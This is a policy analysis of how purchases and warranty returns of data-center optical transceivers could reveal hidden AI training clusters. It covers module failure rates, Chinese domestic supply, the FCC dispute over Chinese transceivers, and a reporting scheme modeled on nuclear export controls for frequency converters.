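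Dirty or badly seated connectors can also make a link flap, according to Cisco's Bill Gartner in Data Center Frontier's *AI Clusters and the New Economics of Data Center Optics*. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) notes that in plug-in modules, a dust particle crossing the light's path is enough. A technician can fix these faults by cleaning the fiber end or plugging the module in again. The module has to be replaced only if it still doesn't work after that, and only then might a supplier receive an order.

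### The 26-minute estimate

The best-known figure for network failures in a large cluster comes from Patel and Nishball. They supposed that each link between a server's network card and its leaf switch fails once in five years on average. Five years have

5 × 365 × 24 × 60 = 2,628,000 minutes,

so with 100,000 such links the first failure would come after an average of

2,628,000 / 100,000 = 26.28 minutes.

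At that rate there would be 20,000 failures a year, and if each one used up a module, the owner would need that many replacements for these links alone. If the links between switches failed equally often, the total for a three-tier network would be 60,000 a year, or a fifth of the 300,000 modules in the first order. A monitor would have a good chance of noticing orders that large.

The true number is probably much lower. Patel and Nishball chose the five-year figure, rather than measuring it, to show that even reliable links cause frequent failures in a large cluster. They were also estimating how often a training run would stop, which can happen because of a link flap or an overheated network card. They note that much of a server's downtime is spent on restarts that fix the problem.

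The result also depends heavily on the assumed lifetime and the number of links. Patel and Nishball assumed that each two-port module of the kind Microsoft and OpenAI use in their servers fails once in four years. With half as many modules, the first failure comes after 42 minutes, and the yearly total falls to 12,500.

### What operators have measured

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) collects failure data from several large operators. Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024, on about 16,000 GPUs, was interrupted 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate, 100,000 GPUs would have about 18,000 interruptions a year from all causes, including software and the GPUs themselves. The 26-minute estimate gives a higher number for server links alone.

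Optics probably caused only a small part of Meta's interruptions. *SHIFT* (2025) attributes 6.7% of Alibaba's training failures to optics and another 9.1% to network cards. If optics had the same share at Meta, they would have stopped its run about 28 times, equivalent to roughly 1,200 times a year for 100,000 GPUs. Many more modules could have broken, because a run can survive a failed link between switches. Meta also used copper between servers and leaf switches, so the cluster had no optical modules on those links, where a failure does the most damage.

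ByteDance recorded 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures in three months. These totals cover far more than the network, so they don't give a failure rate for transceivers.

Alibaba's count of failed links is more useful. Each month, 0.057% of its links between network cards and leaf switches fail. That is about 0.7% a year, or 680 failures per 100,000 links. Patel and Nishball's assumption gives roughly 30 times as many.

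Google's rate is about twice as high. According to Converge Digest, Google's Ryohei Urata said in a talk that a typical TPU v4 cluster has about a million optical links, and that a daily failure rate of 0.004% means 40 failures a day. That is 1.5% of links a year. Urata was illustrating how even a low rate causes trouble, so the figure may not be an exact measurement. The cluster he described must contain many pods, since *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) reports that one pod of 4,096 TPUs has only 6,144 optical links. At that rate, a single pod would have a link failure about every four days.

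Meta's reliability tests suggest a similar rate. Patel and colleagues report that one common type of plug-in module averages 550,000 hours between failures across Meta, which means 1.6% fail each year. But the test counted hours per 400G port, and this type of module has two ports. If the 550,000 hours are also per port, 3.2% of modules fail each year. The plug-in modules that Meta tested alongside co-packaged switches are weaker evidence because they had run for only about two million hours in total, according to Converge Digest. At Meta's reported rates, that would mean two to four failures.

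Borrill also reproduces an industry slide from November 2025 that assumes each module runs 10 million hours between hard failures and 300,000 hours between flaps. At those rates, flaps are more than thirty times as common as hard failures, and fewer than 0.1% of modules have a hard failure in a year. Borrill did not check the slide, and its figures are inconsistent. It lists seven days between hard failures for a cluster with a million modules, but 10 million hours per module implies ten hours.

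### Yearly replacements for 100,000 accelerators

The example cluster of 100,000 H100s has three tiers, 300,000 two-port modules and 300,000 links. The table applies each rate to the whole network, assuming every failure uses up one module.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly failure rate | Modules replaced per year | Share of first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry slide, hard failures only | 0.09% | 260 | 0.1% |
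| Alibaba, server links | 0.7% | 2,100 | 0.7% |
| Google, optical links | 1.5% | 4,400 | 1.5% |
| Meta, if the hours are per module | 1.6% | 4,800 | 1.6% |
| Meta, if the hours are per port | 3.2% | 9,600 | 3.2% |
| Patel and Nishball's assumption | 20% | 60,000 | 20% |

A reasonable range is 1,000 to 5,000 modules a year. The lower end assumes that about half of Alibaba's link failures have other causes, such as a faulty network card or a damaged fiber. The upper end is roughly what Google's and Meta's figures imply if every failure requires a replacement module. The total could reach 10,000 if Meta's hours are per port.

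At $500 each, 5,000 modules cost $2.5 million, compared with $150 million for the first order. About 420 would arrive each month, weighing 42 kilograms in total. If an order for 250,000 modules doesn't show up in world shipment figures, an order for 5,000 won't either, so a monitor would need records of individual buyers.

The range depends on the number of modules per accelerator. Using copper cables to connect the servers would lower it by a third. A group of CloudMatrix systems with 100,000 Ascend chips has 1.8 million modules, so at the same failure rates it would need 6,000 to 30,000 replacements a year. Clusters with co-packaged switches would need fewer replacements.

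### What a stream of small orders could show

Suppose a trading company buys 250 fast modules every month for two years, mostly for switches and some for servers. It could explain a single large order by saying the modules were for resale or for a project that fell through. Regular orders for the same few models are harder to explain this way, because they suggest that someone is using the equipment and wearing it out.

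The orders would not show how large the cluster is, because a cluster that needs 3,000 replacement modules a year could have anywhere from 60,000 to 300,000 accelerators. They also might not come from a single cluster, since a reseller with a few hundred small customers could sell the same number.

A builder can avoid this trail of replacement orders by buying spares at the start. Five years of replacements at the highest rate in the range come to 25,000 modules, which would add 8% to the first order and cost $12.5 million. The larger order would hardly look suspicious, because a storage network alone can add more modules than that. Ordinary owners also keep spares, which Patel and Nishball consider necessary on site for any large cluster.

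Some systems have built-in spare capacity. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes an Ironwood pod as having 144 racks of 64 TPUs. The pod can run four large jobs on 128 of the racks, which leaves 16 spare racks containing 1,536 transceivers. At Urata's failure rate, the pod would lose about 200 transceivers a year, so technicians who took parts from the spare racks could go more than seven years without ordering any.

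An owner could even leave broken modules between switches in place. At a failure rate of 1.5% a year, about 7% of the links between switches would be dead after five years. A network like OpenAI's automatically sends traffic around dead links, so losing them would probably slow training only slightly. The owner would still have to replace broken modules at the servers, because a server that loses its connection can't take part in training.

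Inference clusters and ordinary cloud data centers also order replacements steadily, since their modules run around the clock and presumably fail about as often as those in training clusters. Gartner expects inference systems to be smaller than training clusters but far more widespread, so there will be more replacement orders that have nothing to do with training. A large cloud company with 10 million modules in use would need 33,000 to 170,000 replacements a year. If it also had a hidden cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the extra 1,000 to 5,000 replacements would not stand out.

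Urgent orders might be slightly better evidence of training. In a conventional network, one bad link can force every GPU in a training run to stop and return to the last checkpoint, while an inference operator can usually send users to other machines. Gartner says that, according to Cisco's largest customers, link flaps (links repeatedly dropping and reconnecting) can reduce the efficiency of GPU clusters by as much as 40%. An owner with that problem would want new modules quickly. But OpenAI's experience suggests that better network software makes replacements much less urgent, and any owner with spares can wait for the next delivery.

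### What makers' repair records would add

When a customer returns a faulty module under warranty, the maker usually learns its serial number, the fault and the address for the replacement. The serial number identifies the original sale. A monitor with access to these records could therefore discover a large purchase it had missed, even if the owner returned only a few modules.

The records could also show that someone lied about the first order. Suppose a trading company bought 300,000 modules and claimed to have resold them to hundreds of small customers. If 2,000 of them fail and are returned over the next year, and nearly all the replacements go to one address, the modules are probably in one place. The address might belong to a repair broker, but the monitor would still know whom to ask about the modules' location.

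Makers probably have good failure records for their largest customers. Urata said that Google exchanges failure data with its suppliers quickly, and that the suppliers who improve reliability fastest get the orders. Records for smaller buyers are probably less complete, especially when a reseller handles the returns.

The number of returns does not reliably indicate how many modules are broken, because technicians often set aside modules that still work. EXFO's *Unlocking transceiver savings at scale for AI data centers* describes two large deployments, one at a cloud company and one at a financial institution, whose staff found healthy modules among those they had written off. EXFO sells test equipment, so it has an interest in making the problem look common. Still, owners who test their modules will return fewer of them and order fewer replacements. Returns also come from outside the AI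 industry, as the financial institution's case illustrates.

An owner who wants to stay hidden can throw broken modules away instead of returning them under warranty. For 5,000 modules a year, this costs $2.5 million, about a thousandth of what the GPUs cost. Repair records would therefore mainly expose owners who don't expect anyone to check them, or whose reseller returns the modules without asking.

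## Monitoring a Chinese program that buys from Chinese makers

Most of the methods so far work only if the equipment crosses a border or comes from a supplier independent of the cluster's owner. A Chinese government program might meet neither condition. It could connect Huawei accelerators in a Chinese data center with Chinese switches and modules, and no finished equipment would pass through customs. Some of the parts inside would still come from abroad, so what an outsider can see depends largely on how many of the parts China makes itself.

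### What China makes and what it still imports

Chinese firms can supply all the modules a cluster needs. Huagong Technology, a manufacturer in Wuhan, is ready to mass-produce 1.6T modules, according to GMT Eight's *Huagong Technology* (2026). Newswav's *From optical modules to chips* (2026) reports that the company also launched a 12.8T module in March 2026, which has the capacity of eight 1.6T modules. A monitor who counted modules without checking their speed would badly underestimate the capacity of a network built with 12.8T modules.

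Huawei, H3C, Ruijie and ZTE all sell switches with 400G and 800G ports. Huawei designs its own switch chips, but H3C and Ruijie have relied on American ones, mostly Broadcom's, for their fastest models. Centec, the best-known independent Chinese designer, has chips that forward at least 25.6 Tbit/s, about a quarter of the rate of Broadcom's Tomahawk 6. That is still enough for 64 ports at 400G, as many as Nvidia's InfiniBand switch for the H100 has, so a builder could connect even a cluster of 65,000 accelerators without American switch chips.

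China depends most on imports for DSPs. Caixin Global's *China's AI Component Powerhouse Faces Geopolitical Reckoning* (2026) reports that Chinese firms lag far behind in advanced DSPs, and that module makers also rely on American and Japanese suppliers for high-end EML lasers. Chinese laser makers are catching up, including Yuanjie, which Innolight has invested in. The Chinese government wants domestic firms to supply 45% of the country's 200G EMLs by 2028, which would still leave more than half coming from abroad.

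But 200G lasers are mainly for 1.6T modules. An 800G module usually has eight 100G lanes. The Chinese company Sanan has announced a 100G EML for such modules, according to promotional text reposted in the forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. The claim needs better confirmation, but 100G lasers are an older technology and easier to make.

| Part | Chinese supply in late 2026 | Main remaining imports |
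|---|---|---|
| Modules | 400G and 800G in volume, 1.6T growing | Parts inside the modules |
| Switches | 400G and 800G from several makers | Chips for some of the fastest models |
| Switch ASICs | Huawei's own, and Centec's at 25.6 Tbit/s or more | Broadcom's and other American chips |
| DSPs | Far behind the leaders | Most DSPs for fast modules |
| Lasers | 100G EMLs and continuous-wave lasers | Many 200G EMLs |

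A builder can avoid the biggest gap by choosing linear-drive modules, as Huawei does at 400G in the CloudMatrix. GMT Eight reports that Huagong has begun delivering 800G versions from its overseas factories. These modules still need amplifiers and other analog chips, some of which may be foreign. A program that accepts 400G links could probably build its whole network without buying any part that a foreign government tracks today.

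### How many modules Chinese buyers need

To notice an unusual purchase inside China, a monitor would have to know how many fast modules Chinese customers normally buy. Nobody publishes a reliable count, and rough estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of three.

The lowest estimate is based on investment. *Global Optical Transceiver Market Strategic Audit 2026*, a market report of uncertain quality, puts AI spending by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at $22.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2025. At that rate, they would have spent about $30 billion over the full year, compared with more than $360 billion for the large North American cloud companies. If module purchases were proportional to spending, the three Chinese firms would have bought 8% of the 42 million modules of 400G or faster that makers shipped worldwide, or 3.3 million. This estimate excludes ByteDance, Huawei, the state telecom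 carriers and the government.

The two largest module makers alone sold more than that in China. Innolight sold about 3.1 million modules there, and Eoptolink's domestic revenue equals another 800,000 at Innolight's average Chinese price. These figures include some slower modules but exclude sales by every other Chinese maker.

According to the same market report, the Asia-Pacific region accounts for 20 to 25% of the modules deployed worldwide, which would be 8 to 11 million in 2025. China had about a quarter of AI servers that year, which suggests a number near the top of this range.

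Manufacturing capacity gives another estimate for 2026. TrendForce expects Chinese makers to have 56% of the world's capacity, including 46% at firms that mainly serve North America, according to figures published by I-Connect007. The remaining 10% presumably serves mostly Chinese buyers. Makers shipped almost 20 million fast modules in the first quarter, according to Cignal AI, or about 80 million a year without further growth. Ten percent of that is 8 million. If the export-oriented firms also sell a tenth of their output in China, the total sold there is nearly 12 million. A quarter of world shipments would be 20 million.

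Huawei's own systems offer a partial check on these estimates. The thousand or more CloudMatrix systems deployed since March 2025 needed about 7 million 400G modules, or roughly 4 million a year. The lower estimates are probably too low, because Huawei can make modules itself and market researchers may miss the ones it uses internally. The companies that Goldman Sachs visited expect Chinese demand to exceed 50 million modules. Even if they meant 2027, this would be two and a half times the highest estimate here for 2026.

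A range of 8 to 20 million modules is too wide for finding a hidden cluster. The difference of 12 million would supply the switches for 4.8 million H100s in three-tier networks. Even in CloudMatrix systems, which use more modules per chip, it would cover about 670,000 Ascend chips.

China also has legitimate demand for optical transceivers that a monitor could mistake for a training cluster's. In January 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission and other agencies called for 400G and 800G optical links between the country's computing hubs and the places that use them. Many of those links are long enough to need coherent modules, which helps to distinguish them from links inside a cluster if the records give the module type.

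### What an outsider could still see

Imported DSPs are the best remaining evidence for an outsider. The American government could require Broadcom and Marvell to report their deliveries to each Chinese module maker. But most of those chips leave China inside modules. Innolight sold 21 million modules in 2025, about 18 million of them to foreign customers. The monitor would have to subtract these foreign sales to find how many modules stayed in China. A 3% error in the foreign sales figure would be 540,000 modules, enough for 216,000 H100s. Innolight also makes modules in Thailand, so the monitor would need to know which factory received the chips.

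Laser imports would be weaker evidence, because a builder who stayed with 800G or slower transceivers could use Chinese lasers. Imports of 200G EMLs would mostly reflect growth in the production of 1.6T transceivers, many of them for American customers.

Many of the relevant makers publish accounts. Innolight, Eoptolink, Ruijie, ZTE and Centec are listed, as is H3C's parent company, Unisplendour. Huawei is unlisted but publishes an annual report, which doesn't give unit sales of switches or modules. Chinese companies often call their largest customers "Customer A" and "Customer B" in their reports. Since July 2025, rules from China's securities regulator have set out how listed companies can withhold information involving state secrets. A supplier to a secret program could therefore legally omit the contract. Its revenue would normally include the sale, but a single order would be hard to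 identify in the total.

Public tenders give much more detail. In April 2024 China Mobile, a state-owned carrier, invited bids for nearly 8,000 AI servers, which would hold about 64,000 accelerators at eight per server. The notice listed only 60 switches as a separate item. A three-tier network for that many accelerators takes about 5,000 switches with 64 ports, so China Mobile must have planned either to get most of them with the servers or to buy them in another purchase. The servers in the notice were therefore much better evidence of a very large project than the network equipment.

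Private cloud companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance don't have to publish tenders, and a military buyer can keep its tenders secret. Tenders are therefore most useful for showing how much known buyers are building. A monitor with a good estimate of domestic sales could subtract those projects from it.

### If China's government cooperated

China could arguably become the world's best source of records if its government agreed to open them. Its firms make more than half of all fast modules and assemble many of the switches. The tax authority receives an electronic invoice for most domestic business sales, showing the buyer, the goods and the price. Officials could combine these invoices with customs declarations and makers' shipping records to follow modules from the factory to the first buyer, and often to a data center. An American monitor would have to collect similar records from many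 companies in several countries.

Chinese makers' records would also cover other countries' clusters. Cignal AI estimates that large American cloud companies account for over 60% of Innolight's business. At that share, they bought about $1.6 billion of its products in the first quarter of 2026, or a fifth of the world market for data-center optics. An agreement that opened Innolight's records could reveal as much about American clusters as about Chinese ones. This gives China something to offer in a negotiation, but American companies might object to sharing their plans with a rival government.

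The government supplying the records could also own the hidden cluster, so it could leave out a factory, change the invoices or tell a maker to report modules as scrap. A monitor would need evidence from outside China's control, and the most practical kind is records of DSP deliveries from American firms. These records will become less useful as Chinese DSPs improve, so an agreement would get the most from Chinese cooperation if it began soon and allowed inspectors into the module factories.

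### The American dispute over Chinese transceivers

The United States may meanwhile stop buying new Chinese modules for reasons unrelated to monitoring AI. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorize almost any electronic device that emits radio waves, even as a side effect, before companies can import or sell it. It cannot authorize equipment on its Covered List, a register of products that the government considers a national security threat. The list originally named companies such as Huawei. Since December 2025 the FCC has added whole categories of foreign-made equipment, beginning with drones and consumer routers.

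Electronics360 reports that the Pentagon put Innolight on a separate list of alleged Chinese military companies in June 2026, and that Innolight denied the designation. According to ChinaTalk, this list binds only the Pentagon. The listing did not stop cloud companies from buying Innolight's modules.

The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), adopted on July 22, denies authorization to a device that contains "logic-bearing" hardware from a company named on the Covered List, if the FCC would have refused the same device from that company. Two commenters mentioned optical transceivers. The FCC declined for now to cover components from every company under a foreign adversary's control, because the record contained too little support for doing so.

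The component rule took effect on October 13. Nine days later, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), the FCC announced that it had blocked a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter because they contained chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. The rule does not apply to Innolight or Eoptolink, which are not on the Covered List.

On August 4 Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a wider measure that would reach them, a ban on imports of new models of Chinese transceivers, and hoped to have it in force by the end of the year. Innolight replied that the FCC had issued no such document, and Eoptolink said it could not verify the report, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026). By the end of the week Innolight's shares had fallen 10% and those of its American competitor Coherent had risen 17%.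 Lawyers at Arnold & Porter expect the FCC to use the Covered List for any such ban, according to the firm's *FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026).

Nobody outside the government knows whether the ban would depend on a maker's nationality or on where it builds the module. Innolight sells abroad under the name TeraHop and has been adding factories in Southeast Asia. Cignal AI points out that a maker could easily get around a rule based on country of origin, while a rule that names companies would still cover modules they build in Thailand. TrendForce thinks the measure could also extend to co-packaged optics and to switches that contain Chinese optical parts.

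Officials worry that China could use transceivers to steal data, install malware or disrupt data centers. The FCC defends its component rule by arguing that a compromised chip can undermine a whole device and is very hard to detect. ChinaTalk accepts that sabotage is possible but finds no basis for the claim about spying, because cloud companies encrypt their traffic before it reaches the module. Cignal AI, which makes its money from the optics industry, sees no real security risk. The critics have the better argument on spying, but disruption is harder to dismiss because a module can cause it by failing, without any access to the data.

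American cloud companies have mostly argued about supply. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, CoreWeave and Cisco told White House officials that complying could take up to a decade, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026). The companies have an interest in making the change sound hard, but independent estimates also suggest it would be slow. Analysts told Caixin Global that makers outside China could meet only 20 to 30% of demand, and Cignal AI thinks it would take the contract manufacturer Fabrinet years to replace the Chinese suppliers.

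AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026) reports that officials were considering a compromise that would limit the ban to 3.2T modules, according to two people familiar with the discussions who spoke to Reuters. Suppliers don't expect to make these modules in large numbers until 2028. Lawmakers from both parties had introduced a narrower bill in September that would keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive federal systems.

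Cignal AI predicted in August that the ban would not last, but Reuters reported on November 18 that the ban was moving forward despite the lobbying, though the administration could still shelve it. The next day the FCC voted on a separate measure to limit Chinese carriers' access to American phone numbers. China's commerce ministry responded on November 22 by accusing the agency of trying to separate the two countries' telecom industries, according to Global Times' *China opposes unwarranted US targeting of Chinese telecom companies*. The FCC had still not published a ban on transceivers.

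### What two separate supply chains would hide

If the ban succeeds, China will learn less about American clusters. Innolight and Eoptolink now know the number, speed and delivery dates of the modules their American customers order, and the Chinese government could ask them for this information. With separate supply chains, it would have to rely on public accounts and announcements. These describe commercial data centers fairly well, but a secret American program could then buy all its modules from American or allied makers, which would make it as hard for China to detect as a Chinese program is for the United States.

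American monitoring of China could become more accurate at first. If Innolight made modules only for Chinese buyers, it would need about 3.1 million DSPs a year at its 2025 level of domestic sales, instead of 21 million. An American monitor would no longer have to subtract 18 million exported modules, and a 3% error would amount to 93,000 modules, enough for 37,000 H100s instead of 216,000.

This improvement would last only while Chinese makers kept buying American DSPs. A ban would give them another reason to replace those chips, and the American government might restrict their sale. Once Chinese DSPs were good enough, Broadcom's and Marvell's records would contain little information about Chinese modules.

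A ban limited to 3.2T modules would delay all of this. Chinese makers would keep selling 800G and 1.6T modules to American companies, so both governments could still see most of what they see now until at least 2028.

China could also retaliate by stopping exports of indium phosphide. American companies told officials they feared this. American laser makers would then need wafers from elsewhere. Coherent has signed a letter of intent for up to $50 million in federal funding toward its expansion in Texas, according to Electronics360. By stopping exports, the Chinese government would also lose the information about foreign laser makers that it now gets from their suppliers' export permits.

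## Turning purchases into a reporting system: the nuclear precedent

Companies and customs offices keep purchase records for their own purposes, so a monitor has to work with whatever those records contain. An agreement could instead require sellers and buyers of network equipment to report their transactions. Governments have tried something similar since the late 1970s with frequency converters, which are industrial power supplies that can also run uranium enrichment centrifuges.

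### How a power supply became a watched good

A gas centrifuge separates the isotopes of uranium by spinning uranium gas in a tube. The tube's speed depends on the frequency of the current that feeds its motor. For the simplest type of motor,

revolutions per minute = 60 × frequency in hertz.

A centrifuge's tube must spin tens of thousands of times a minute, which takes current at many hundreds of hertz. Mains current at 50 Hz would spin it only 3,000 times a minute. A frequency converter, which British officials called an inverter, supplies the higher-frequency current and keeps it steady. Some machine tools, vacuum pumps and textile machines also need high-frequency current.

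Pakistan approached Emerson, an American-owned manufacturer in Swindon, England, in 1975. Officials who handled security for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, noticed the approach but did nothing, according to an archive's summary of a British letter, *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023). The model was unclassified and had many other uses, and governments didn't yet regard Pakistan as a sensitive country.

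According to a British paper attached to a memo by Locke (1978), in *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, British officials suspected by 1976 that the converters were for a centrifuge plant but found no legal power to stop the sale. Emerson shipped the first converters in 1977. In March 1978 the company alerted the government to a much larger enquiry. The buyer's agent said the converters were for a textile mill, but a British diplomat in Pakistan knew the mill and reported that it had no spinning equipment. The best evidence came from a seller who recognized the specification and a diplomat who knew the mill.

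The Labour MP Frank Allaun raised the purchases in Parliament that July. The energy secretary replied that the government now controlled equipment "specially designed" for centrifuges, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W* (1978). That wording didn't cover general-purpose converters. Britain closed the gap on November 9 by requiring a license for any converter with a multi-phase output of 600 to 2,000 Hz. Allaun claimed that a third of the order had left by then. Both the rule and his claim are in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979).

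One disputed shipment shows how hard it was to judge such goods from their description. The government described equipment shipped in August 1978 as a common industrial power supply (*Page 9 from FCO 372113* (2023)). A year later, Allaun said that it had proved relevant to the weapons program, and a minister of the next government replied that he could not account for his predecessors' decision (Hansard's *HC Deb 09 July 1979 vol 970 c39W* (1979)).

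Britain also asked other governments to refuse the order, but Japan, for example, had no power to control such exports at the time, according to *Pages 13-15 from FCO 37 /2114* (2023). In an article for the Washington Institute, a journalist recalls revealing in December 1980 that converters bought in Canada had gone to a trading company in Dubai. By August 1981, the United States had sent other governments about 300 protests over nuclear-related sales to Pakistan.

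An American official judged these efforts relatively successful at slowing the enrichment program, according to the National Security Archive (2011), although his agency prepared the protests. Pakistan still built its enrichment plant and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The controls probably delayed the program, but they began after Pakistan had obtained working examples and trained its engineers. An agreement on AI would therefore need its reporting rules in place before anyone had a reason to hide a purchase.

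### What the nuclear lists require

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their nuclear exports, publishes its rules through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as document INFCIRC/254. Part 1 covers equipment made for nuclear use. Part 2, which the group added in 1992, covers dual-use goods.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which converters | Those specially designed or prepared for centrifuge motors | Any that can drive a motor |
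| Output frequency | 600 Hz or more | 600 Hz or more |
| Frequency control | Better than 0.2% | Better than 0.2% |
| Smallest power output | None | 40 volt-amperes |

Both parts apply to converters with multi-phase output. Exporters can ship a listed item abroad if they have a license. Members tell each other which dual-use exports they have refused so that a buyer can't simply try another country.

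States that have accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol must also report exports of Part 1 equipment. Within 60 days of the end of each quarter, they report the identity and quantity of the goods, the date, and the intended place of use. The IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm the details. This is close to what a monitor of AI clusters would want, but it has two large gaps. The reports exclude sales within a country, and they exclude Part 2 goods, so a converter sold as a textile drive never appears in them.

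### A purchase that analysts misread

In 2001 Iraq tried to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes, each 81 millimeters wide. Part 2 lists such tubes above 75 millimeters because they can serve as centrifuge rotors. The CIA concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its enrichment program. Centrifuge specialists at the Energy Department disagreed, partly because the 3.3-millimeter walls were much thicker than a good rotor needs. The dimensions matched those of an artillery rocket that Iraq already made. The American government used the tubes in its case for the 2003 invasion. Inspectors found afterward that the tubes had been for rockets.

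The threshold worked as intended, since it drew attention to goods that Iraq was not allowed to import. The analysts erred by treating a technical match as evidence of purpose and giving too little weight to another use that matched better. A monitor who sees a new cloud company buy 300,000 fast transceivers could make the same mistake.

### Why transceivers are harder to watch than converters

British defense analysts thought that one converter could drive about 1,000 centrifuges, and a press report in *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023) put Emerson's disputed contract at 12 large units. Each unit therefore mattered, unlike any single transceiver in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators.

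| | Fast frequency converters | Transceivers of 400G or faster |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Companies in at least 15 countries, by a British estimate of 1978 that included likely makers | A dozen or more significant firms, most of them Chinese |
| Units sold a year | No public count, but far fewer than ordinary motor drives | More than 42 million in 2025 |
| Units per suspect project | Dozens | Tens or hundreds of thousands |
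| Legitimate share | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Does a threshold separate the uses? | Partly: most motors need less than 600 Hz | No: declared and hidden clusters use the same modules |
| How fast the threshold dates | Hardly at all: 600 Hz since 1978 | Within a few years |

The fifth row shows the most serious difference. A converter found on a milling machine has an innocent explanation, but an inspector who finds a transceiver in an AI cluster still has to check whether the owner declared the cluster. Inspectors therefore have to trace the purchase to a site, not just to a type of use.

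Several makers of motor drives cap their standard models just below the 600 Hz control threshold to avoid needing export licenses. Some of these caps exist only in software, so the Nuclear Suppliers Group expanded its control list to include the software and keys that remove them.

The same thing happened when the United States tried a network threshold. An October 2022 rule required a license to export a chip to China if it met a computing threshold and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions. The rule covered Nvidia's A100, which reached exactly 600. Nvidia responded with the A800, which reached 400, and then with the H800, the chip in DeepSeek's training cluster. The H800 had the same computing speed for AI as the H100, but its bandwidth was 400 instead of 900. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the bandwidth test and relied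 on measures of computing performance.

The two tests failed because a chip had to meet both, so a designer could escape them by lowering whichever specification was easier to lower. The bandwidth test also applied mostly to scale-up links, and the H800 kept its 400G connections to the back-end network. A reporting rule would be harder to design around if either high speed or large total capacity triggered it.

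### Whether export controls cover this equipment today

Ordinary data-center transceivers and switches face few export controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 governments coordinate controls on dual-use goods, has no entry that restricts them by port speed. The American entries as of 2025 are below.

| American entry | What it covers | Effect on a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 5A991 | Most transceivers and many switches | No license for most commercial buyers, including those in China |
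| 5A002 and 5A992 | Switches with certain encryption functions | Usually exportable under an exception or without a license |
| 4A003.g | Equipment specially designed to combine computers over links faster than 2 gigabytes per second | License for some destinations, with exceptions |
| 4A090 | Computers that contain restricted AI chips | License for China and some other countries |

One of the thresholds in 5A991 is 45 Mbit/s, and an 800G module is nearly 18,000 times as fast. The 4A003.g threshold is equivalent to 16 Gbit/s, which every current AI network exceeds, but the words "specially designed" exclude most general-purpose equipment. It is less clear whether they exclude an InfiniBand switch, so a monitor would need to check how the switch's maker classifies it.

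Whether a sale needs a license can depend more on the buyer than on the product. Sellers need a license to send even 5A991 goods to embargoed countries, to companies on the Entity List such as Huawei, or to many military users. A separate rule restricts chips and components that the seller knows are for a large Chinese supercomputer. These rules apply only to equipment under American jurisdiction, so they don't cover many of the modules that Chinese firms make. None of the rules provides outside monitors with a count of sales.

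### How a reporting system could work

The agreement would first need to define which purchases count. One possible threshold is 4,000 Tbit/s of transceiver capacity in any twelve months, equivalent to 5,000 800G modules and enough for an all-optical, two-tier network of 2,500 H100s or 1,250 GB300s. A second threshold of 3,000 Tbit/s of switch port capacity, which also corresponds to 2,500 H100s, could catch builders who use copper or co-packaged optics. Counting capacity instead of modules keeps the rule usable when buyers move to faster products, though officials would still have to review it every year or two.

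Module makers, switch makers and resellers would report each sale to buyers above the threshold, including sales within their own country. Each report would list the buyer, model, serial numbers, delivery address and date. DSP makers would report what they deliver to each module maker, which would help expose factories that report too few modules. Owners would also declare the equipment they already have, because otherwise a buyer could claim that new modules were old stock. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar starting inventory for AI chips, with inspectors checking the declarations.

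Before delivery, the buyer would sign an end-user statement that gives the site, the purpose, and the number and type of accelerators, and commits the buyer to reporting any resale. A statement about a site is more useful than a promise about purpose, because someone can visit the site and check. British officials decided in 1978 not to ask Pakistan for an assurance about the converters, because they expected a denial, which would have forced them to allow the export or accuse Pakistan of lying.

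Sellers should also report suspicious enquiries that don't lead to a sale. Emerson did so again in 1980, when it told the British government about another possible Pakistani order (*Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023)). Wasil and colleagues describe a similar duty in American banking, where a report of suspicious activity led investigators to an international bribery scheme. They suggest that banks could flag unusual purchases of AI hardware.

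A registry would then compare the seller's report with the buyer's declaration of what arrived, where it is installed, and what is in storage. The errors in matching individual sales don't grow with the market, as they do when a monitor subtracts declared totals from world shipments. But matching can't find a module that neither side reports, so a monitor would need both methods.

If the records disagree, the registry would first ask both companies for an explanation. If their answers don't resolve it, the registry could look for the declared building in satellite images and compare its power supply with the number of accelerators. Inspectors would visit only the sites still in question. The Additional Protocol usually gives IAEA inspectors access on 24 hours' notice. Wasil and colleagues also cite Blue Lantern, an American program that checks arms buyers before and after shipment.

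### How many alarms would be false

Suppose the registry receives reports of 4,000 purchases a year, two of which are for hidden clusters. At an average of nearly 16,000 modules each, the 4,000 purchases would account for all 63 million fast modules that TrendForce expected for 2026. The other assumptions follow.

- The first comparison flags 5% of honest purchases and 80% of those for hidden clusters.
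- Written questions clear 90% of the honest cases and, by mistake, 10% of the hidden ones.
- Checks from outside the site clear 80% of the remaining honest cases and 10% of the hidden ones.

| Stage | Honest purchases left | Hidden clusters left | Chance that a remaining case is a hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 3,998 | 2 | 0.05% |
| After comparing records | 200 | 1.6 | 0.8% |
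| After written questions | 20 | 1.4 | 7% |
| After outside checks | 4 | 1.3 | 24% |

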